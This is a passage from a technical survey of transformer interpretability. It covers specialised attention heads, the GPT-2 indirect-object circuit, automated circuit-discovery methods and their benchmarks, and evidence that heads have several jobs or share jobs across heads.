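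Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector (FV) heads, they first averaged each head's output over correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and inserted the average:

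$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A head with a high score can provide the task information that the shuffled prompt lacks.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The two scores were still correlated, and FV heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This could have misled earlier ablation studies, because removing the top induction heads also removes some that work as FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top FV heads when ablating induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when ablating FV heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads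 then hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still hurt it badly.

By contrast, removing induction heads worsened the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with scale. Together, these results show at least a relative double dissociation, in which each group of heads matters more for one of the two measures. They also explain much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who had mainly measured the token-loss difference, and in smaller models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

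The two groups may still be linked through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and no head shifted from FV to induction. Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism. They also consider that FV heads might combine induction with something else, but this fits poorly with the damage done by removing FV heads that have low induction scores.

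In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) report a training experiment that makes copying look less necessary as a stepping stone. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that completed an already repeated pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. This removed most of the incentive to learn copying, and accuracy on repeated random strings was 66% below that of an ordinary model. Only one of the 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps.

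The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. Its accuracy averaged 19.5% over 34 tasks whose answers it had to generate rather than copy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed FV heads, and its few-shot accuracy depended on them, so FV heads don't need the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads to form. Some induction remained, however, and a weak form of it may still help FV heads to form. The main comparison used only one training run per condition.

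The division of labour also depends on how engineers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of the 3-billion-parameter class: a standard 36-layer transformer, one that grew from four layers by duplicating blocks of layers, and one that ran the same eight-layer block twice. Yin and Steinhardt's pattern held in all three, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one, even for few-shot tasks. In the grown model, duplicating layers also duplicated the function of their heads. Its 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of them from only two.

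### Other heads with named jobs

Some of the earliest named heads track position and grammar. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. The heads that mattered most consistently attended to neighbouring words, linked grammatically related words, or picked out rare ones. According to Kadem and Zheng, Clark and colleagues described grammatical heads the same year, including ones that connected "her" to "lawyer" or a determiner to its noun. The evidence for these heads came only from attention patterns.

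Copy-suppression heads counteract induction heads. If earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, a copy-suppression head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit, which limits careless repetition. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this behaviour to two heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10. Most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss is direct. Up to half of its indirect effect runs through L11H10, which does the same job one layer later. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. Some self-repair is therefore a by-product of two heads having the same job. Weaker versions also appear in Pythia models, which, unlike GPT-2, were trained without dropout.

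Successor heads promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "4" after "3". Their OV circuit has to transform what it reads, whereas an induction head's mostly copies. Successor heads are therefore awkward for methods that split attention into features with one output direction each, because every item needs a different output. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observe in *HeadVis* that such methods break succession into many features, even if it is better understood as one behaviour.

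Retrieval heads fetch a particular item from a long text. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, looked for them in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with 448 heads. They hid a fact, such as a number, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asked the model for it. For each head, they replaced its activation with the one from a prompt containing a different number, and held all later attention outputs fixed so that other heads could not compensate. Only 29 heads (6.5%) changed the score by 1% or more, while 407 changed it by less than 0.5%.

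They then checked the ranking against the model's actual answers. Knocking out the top few heads, about 1% of the total, cut retrieval accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while knocking out as many random heads reduced it far less. The important heads were spread across layers, and ten layers contained both critical heads and several that retrieval didn't need, so the head is a better unit of analysis here than the layer. The result shows that these heads are necessary for retrieval, but they may also do other things.

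### What the pruning results show

Michel and colleagues' 2019 ablations of BERT suggested that a model may not need most of its attention heads, even if heads specialise. In the same year, Voita and colleagues attached a learned gate to each encoder head and added a training penalty for open gates. On English–Russian translation, they removed 38 of 48 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, which scores translations against human references on a 100-point scale. The pruning removed heads with recognisable roles last.

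The two findings are compatible because a model can have more heads than jobs for them to do. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines this in a simplified mathematical model with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect. About $H - F$ heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. With 12 heads and four features, about eight could be removed, even though the other four are highly specialised.

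However, pruning does not show that the removed heads did nothing. Some may have duplicated the work of the remaining heads. Voita and colleagues also learned the gates during training, so the remaining heads could have taken over work from the others. And an average translation score can barely change when the model loses a function that few sentences need. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence from later work that a head's effect depends on context and on the other heads, which a single pruning score can't capture.

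Tan and colleagues used head specialisation to reduce the computation a model needs for long texts. Standard attention scores each token against every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces the earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, which takes much less computation but loses exact details. Their method, HydraHead, ranks heads by their importance to both retrieval and general ability, keeps standard attention for the highest-ranked heads, and converts the rest to linear attention. Further training then adapts the model to the change.

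The choice of heads made a large difference. When a quarter of heads kept standard attention, the model found a single item in texts longer than the original model's 32,000-token limit with 82% accuracy. Accuracy was 63% when every layer kept the same fixed share of heads, and 33% when the researchers chose heads at random across the model. With seven converted heads for each standard one, HydraHead roughly matched a design that kept standard attention in a quarter of its layers on retrieval (54% against 56%) and did better on hard reasoning tests (29% against 20%).

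This is good evidence that the ranking identifies heads the model needs, but weaker evidence about what those heads do, since the method needs only a score for each one. The heads not needed for retrieval seem to do other work, because scores on hard reasoning fell from 31.7% to 26.0% as the share of converted heads rose from three quarters to nine tenths. The ranking also depends on the test. Tests that hid numbers produced very similar sets of heads, but tests that hid long random identifiers produced different ones, so Tan and colleagues combined the sets.

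### Checking a description on ordinary text

None of these studies establishes what share of heads has a description that stays accurate on ordinary text. Their counts are narrower, such as the 12 of 128 heads that strongly match prefixes in one model or the 29 of 448 that retrieval depends on in another. Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but only for the task of supplying a missing name. The share with a verified general description is probably small, because a head's behaviour on a chosen task is often a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

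HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, helps researchers to compare the two. It plots all of a model's heads on measures such as the induction score, so that unusual ones stand out. For any one head, it shows the attention pattern on many passages from a large text dataset and lists the tokens that give or receive the most attention. It can also explain an attention score in terms of features, using a ten-million-feature dictionary similar to that of a sparse autoencoder. If the stream at position $i$ is roughly $\sum_a z_a d_a$ and at position $j$ roughly $\sum_b z'_b d_b$, where each $d$ is a feature's direction and each $z$ its strength, then

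$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} z_a z'_b \; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's size. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head attends where it does.

Luger and colleagues applied the tool to four kinds of head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. The clearest case was an induction head that, on a poem, attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The feature pairs showed that the QK circuit matched the "ee" sound instead of the exact word, and the OV circuit then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. This gives a mechanism for a finding by Olsson and colleagues that heads that copied random strings in a 13-billion-parameter model also matched words across languages.

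Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most contained such a question. It also attended to relevant content in dialogue and in sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its one broad job is to find whatever the model is about to mention again, but they are not sure because they have no description precise enough to test against every example. A third head, which tracks the width of a line of text, also has unrelated jobs, including joining the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The examples suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried the years in turn, its strong attention stopped at 1986.

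The fourth head shows that a result can be almost perfect on chosen examples and still describe only part of what a head does. The head seemed to attend between places and people with no obvious connection. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to whatever does not belong, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights also support this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.17). After the head's query and key matrices are applied, they point in partly opposite directions (−0.47), while the similarity between a country and cities elsewhere stays near zero.

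On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some passages mentioned no places, and others mentioned places from only one region. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, so there was a mismatch between places, but the tokens alone did not show it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Luger and colleagues could explain this case only by tracing what the earlier head had written, and they regard the rule about places as one part of the head's behaviour.

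## Circuits: several components carrying out one task

Much of what a transformer does depends on components passing information to one another, as in the "Ivory Coast" example. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a particular task. A circuit might have only one job even if few individual heads do.

The most studied circuit is one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which supplies a missing name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such prompts, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The circuit works roughly as a person might, by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. It uses 26 heads in seven classes.

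### How GPT-2 small gets from two Johns to "Mary"

| Class | Heads | Where they act in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", attending to the first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attending to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attending to "went" | Supply the same signal by a longer route |
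| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", attending to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attending to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attending to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | At "to", mostly attending to the names | Replace the name movers if these are missing |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards with path patching. They looked for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that change what those heads read, and so on towards the input.

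The important information first appears at the second "John". From there, duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went", which a previous-token head has marked as the word after "John". In other contexts, an induction head would then promote "went" as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John", although Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes the position.

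The model makes its prediction at "to", so the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) have to bring the information there. What they write enters the queries of the name movers and contains two signals: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that reversed one or both of them, or that replaced the name with an unrelated one. The resulting logit differences roughly fit a simple sum:

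$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, −1 or, for an unrelated name, 0. Reversing only the position signal should give −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The model then prefers "John", even though the signal about the name itself is still correct.

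The name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name on average and copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues fed a name through a name mover's OV circuit, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers are L10H7 and L11H10, the copy-suppression heads. The backup heads are a looser group. Wang and colleagues selected them by how much they contributed once the name movers were removed, and only four of the eight behave like name movers in the intact model. Two copy both names equally, and one copies "John" more.

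The circuit's 26 heads depend on the MLP layers, which the circuit diagram leaves out. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place. Removing any single one after the first made little difference, but removing all of those after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally. The other heads output their averages over prompts that keep the grammar but use three unrelated names, so they have no right answer. Let $M$ be the full model.

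Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar under further damage, so that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

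$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. If $K$ is the one route that the circuit contains, then the circuit fails without it while the model carries on, which exposes the omission. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the effect the circuit is meant to explain. One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and nobody has an obvious reading of why that mixture matters.

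Minimality requires every component to make a difference in at least one damaged version of the circuit. All 26 heads passed, but some only just. Removing one S-inhibition head when its three partners were already missing cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing one backup head cut it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative name movers had been removed.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it was much easier to show that the 13-head circuit was incomplete, so judging the two by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

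If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause more wrong answers. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while inserting one about John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the proposed circuit, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about it.

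### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes weeks of expert work, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges once the count includes MLPs, the input and the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that does the pruning. Its user supplies the graph of components, clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts at the output and tries to delete each edge that enters a node by giving it its value on the corrupted prompt. Earlier deletions stay in force. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the edge, the edge goes permanently when

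$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the graph's predicted probabilities are from the model's. ACDC then moves on to the nodes whose edges survived. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which need a number above 17, it kept 68 edges, and researchers had already found all of them by hand.

ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge for every prompt pair. Its results depend heavily on the threshold, the corrupted prompts and sometimes the order of testing. If either of two edges is enough on its own, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other. It missed the negative name movers when it scored edges by logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

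Edge attribution patching (EAP) is far cheaper. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient estimate used in attribution patching to edges. An edge from $u$ to $v$ gets the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$ on the clean prompt, and $L$ is the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge for a prompt pair, and the user keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuit better than ACDC did. This is odd for an approximation, especially a rough one. On a task about completing code documentation, its scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP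 first and ACDC on what remains.

EAP typically fails where the metric is flat. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Other metrics can be flat in places too. Suppose an edge carries $a = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one, and the metric is $\min(1, 2a)$. Patching the edge changes the metric by 1, but the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so EAP predicts no effect.

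Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the EAP-IG score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

They used $m = 5$, so the gradients take about five times as much computation. In the example above, if blending moves the edge's value evenly, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

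On a grammar task, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG did not have this problem. But on the missing-name task, both methods levelled off at about 60% faithfulness with logit difference as the metric, while exact patching soon passed 80%. EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, so it can give the wrong scores to edges whose effects depend on one another.

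### Which search methods work best

Comparing methods by how well they recover hand-found circuits assumes that the hand-found circuits are right. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly compared faithfulness instead. They avoided choosing one circuit size by measuring faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of edges to all of them, and computing the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness:

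$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. Zero is best. Some of their scores were:

| Method | Missing name, GPT-2 small | Missing name, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too costly |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

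EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, possibly because it needs so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts. It also tests edges one at a time, which only imperfectly predicts the effect of removing thousands at once. Methods that selected whole components instead of edges did poorly, since keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges.

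*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) later reported the best results on this part of the benchmark with GIM, a method that accounts for some interactions. If a head can find the same information at two positions, lowering its attention to one raises its attention to the other, so neither position seems to matter. GIM adjusts the gradients of the softmax to approximate lowering several attention scores together.

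### Attribution graphs

In circuits of heads and MLPs, a whole MLP layer is usually a single node, even if it does many things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method with finer units in two papers on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's interpretability research series. They first replace the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In these papers' version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later ones.

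The researchers then build a graph for one prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoders got wrong as "error nodes", so that the output is exactly the same. With all of this fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum:

$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $b_t$ is a constant, $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature, token or error node, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$. Each term is an edge, and the researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer. The weights depend on where the heads attend on the prompt, so each prompt needs its own attribution graph. A circuit such as Wang and colleagues' instead describes an average over many prompts.

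The graphs leave a lot out. Error nodes have no interpretation, and without them the substitute model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so in the missing-name task a graph could show that "Mary" reached the final position, but not that the S-inhibition heads had steered the name movers towards it. Anthropic's researchers began to address this in July 2025 by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features.

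A transcoder might also produce the right output by a different method from the MLP it replaces. An MLP could compute the absolute value of a number, for example, while its transcoder memorised the answers for common numbers. Anthropic published a small model of this problem in the same month. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends treating attribution scores as proposals and checking the selected part of the graph by patching or ablation.

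### The same heads in different circuits

The heads in the missing-name circuit don't fit the definition of a module well, because many of them seem to serve other tasks too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a second task, naming the colour of one of the coloured objects listed in the prompt. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads and followed largely the same process.

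However, both tasks require the model to pick one of several items in the prompt and copy it. One could therefore describe the shared heads as a module for selecting and copying that both tasks use. This is reasonable, but supporting it would require showing that ablating the heads impairs both tasks but not unrelated ones.

Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits for less similar tasks share components. They compared pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small by dividing the number of nodes, or edges, that both circuits contain by the number that appear in at least one of them. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, but edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Most circuits also failed almost completely on each other's tasks. GPT-2 small seems to handle different tasks by connecting many of the same components in different ways.

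Overlap between two circuits is a poor measure of whether they share a mechanism. The circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% faithfulness on the capital task, but the capital circuit achieved only 20% on the category task. Hanna and colleagues attribute this difference to the category circuit being larger, and advise running each circuit on the other task instead of counting shared components.

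### How the test changes the score

The missing-name circuit's faithfulness score of 87% depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested it with small changes of method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions.

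A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 93%, but averaging the two percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but often differs from it on individual prompts.

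Miller and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because the choice of ablation changes the task. Replacing a head's output with zero removes any sign that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing it with an average over sentences about names keeps that sign, so the circuit only has to choose between names. In a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, one edge carried only token positions. The model needs that edge under zero ablation, but not under patching from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Three search algorithms had seemed to fail on this and another compiled model, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it with the same ablation that the algorithms used. This explains differences between ablations, but not the spread between prompts under a single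 ablation.

### Several circuits for one task

Different searches often find different circuits for the same task, though we would expect them to find roughly the same one if the task had its own module. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every candidate circuit in small networks and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one subgraph for the missing-name task, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. They also found 20 such subgraphs, and one with only three edges. They could exclude any of those three edges and still find another subgraph that worked.

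Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid way of doing the task, not the only one, and that the model normally works through many partly redundant mechanisms. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The score only required the right name to rank above the wrong one, and all other edges were set to zero, which never happens in normal use. With A's edges removed, the rest of the network chose correctly only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names, even though about 93% of B's edges were still in place. So B can do the task in isolation, but what remained of it was not enough for the model to do the task without A. The 96 edges missing from B may explain this, or B may work only when all other edges are at zero.

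Circuits with different edges may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but those found using tokens of one frequency also worked on tokens of another. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained six small transformers to use two different rules, which the tests distinguished.

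*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in how to extract a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether a circuit is unique may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

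Stricter tests can rule out some alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a system in which components $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, and the output is $A \vee B$ (1 if either is 1). The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are all perfectly faithful, and preferring the smallest still leaves two. If $A is set to 0 when the input is 1, the real system still outputs 1 because of $B$, but the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A, B\}$. This is the reasoning behind Wang and colleagues' completeness test, on which their own circuit did badly.

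Another approach is to test a circuit statistically against random circuits of the same size. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used such a test to show that its circuits' faithfulness was not due to chance. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most a fraction $q$ of random ones. For $q = 0.9$, a circuit that is more faithful than all 29 random circuits it is compared with is significant at the 5% level, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. The test is easy to pass because most random circuits do almost nothing, and passing it does not establish that the circuit is unique, complete or separable from the rest of the model.

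Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. Some researchers also evaluate circuits leniently, keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected connections during testing, repeating the search, and retaining the connections that appear in most runs.

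## Heads with several jobs and jobs spread over several heads

Most of the circuits described so far have whole heads as their parts. This is convenient, but it can mislead. A head may have several unrelated jobs, so we can learn little about its other jobs from its role in one circuit. The same head may also share a job with other heads, in which case studying that head alone won't fully explain the job.

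### How many heads have more than one job?

One attention head in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs does several jobs. Most often it attends to the last few tokens. It also acts as an induction head, and at the start of an indented line of code it attends to an earlier line with a deeper indent. To test whether the model uses these behaviours, researchers redirected the head's attention to the start of the text, only at the position where each behaviour occurs. The accuracy of the model's top prediction fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for attending to previous tokens.

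It is harder to say how common such heads are, because nobody can test a head for every possible job. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to make an estimate for GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the results of all 12 heads, joined into one vector before the output matrix. The direction $d_i$ of any feature then consists of 12 slices, and the length of slice $k$ indicates how much of the feature comes from head $k$:

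$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

The ten features with the highest shares were read through for each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130, about 90%, appear to do at least two different things.

The researchers checked one of the 130 heads, L10H2 (head 2 in layer 10), without using an SAE. Its features had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

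The 90% figure is rough because it depends on people judging whether ten features belong together, and what unites them may be too abstract to notice. The multiple-choice head that Luger and colleagues studied with HeadVis could be an example, since its apparently separate jobs might be one broad job. A head with several jobs could also seem to have only one, because its rarer jobs may not show up in its top ten features.

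Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that some heads in the missing-name circuit signal the position of the repeated name, but had not found how. Three layer 5 features from the same SAEs suggested that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Measured against zero ablation, 93% of the logit difference remained when the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the order around "and", and 43% remained when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

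### Three phrases and two heads

A skip-trigram is a pattern such as "keep … in" followed by "mind", where other words can fill the gap. Elhage and colleagues showed that one head can't promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also promoting "keep … in bay". Two heads could promote one phrase each, but a model with only two heads would have more phrases than heads if it also had to learn "keep … under wraps".

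It can still get all three right. Suppose that whenever head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 2 to the logit of "mind", −1 to "bay" and 1 to "wraps". Head 2 adds −1, 2 and 1. The query side decides which heads attend:

| Current token | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | Head 1 | **2** | −1 | 1 |
| "at" | Head 2 | −1 | **2** | 1 |
| "under" | Both | 1 | 1 | **2** |

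After "under", "wraps" scores highest only because the heads' errors partly cancel. On its own, head 1 seems to promote "mind" there, and head 2 seems to promote "bay". If either head is deleted, the model no longer completes two of the three phrases correctly.

Attention superposition, in which a job is spread over several heads, is the counterpart of feature superposition in the residual stream. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports that it arises in training. The experiment used one-layer toy transformers trained on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

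Heads can also work together without superposition. In a simpler version of the task with two heads, one head made a prediction everywhere and the other cancelled it where it didn't apply. Each head had one clear job, and computing the function required both.

In models trained on ordinary text, the true functions are unknown, so the evidence is indirect. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that a head that looks uninterpretable may have several jobs or may be one part of a distributed computation. Jermyn and colleagues found that their substitute attention features worked much worse when each had to use a single head. They also looked for sharing between layers by training one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and comparing it with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error.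 They count this as significant evidence that attention functions extend across layers, but a joint SAE would also need fewer active features if the two layers moved the same information independently.

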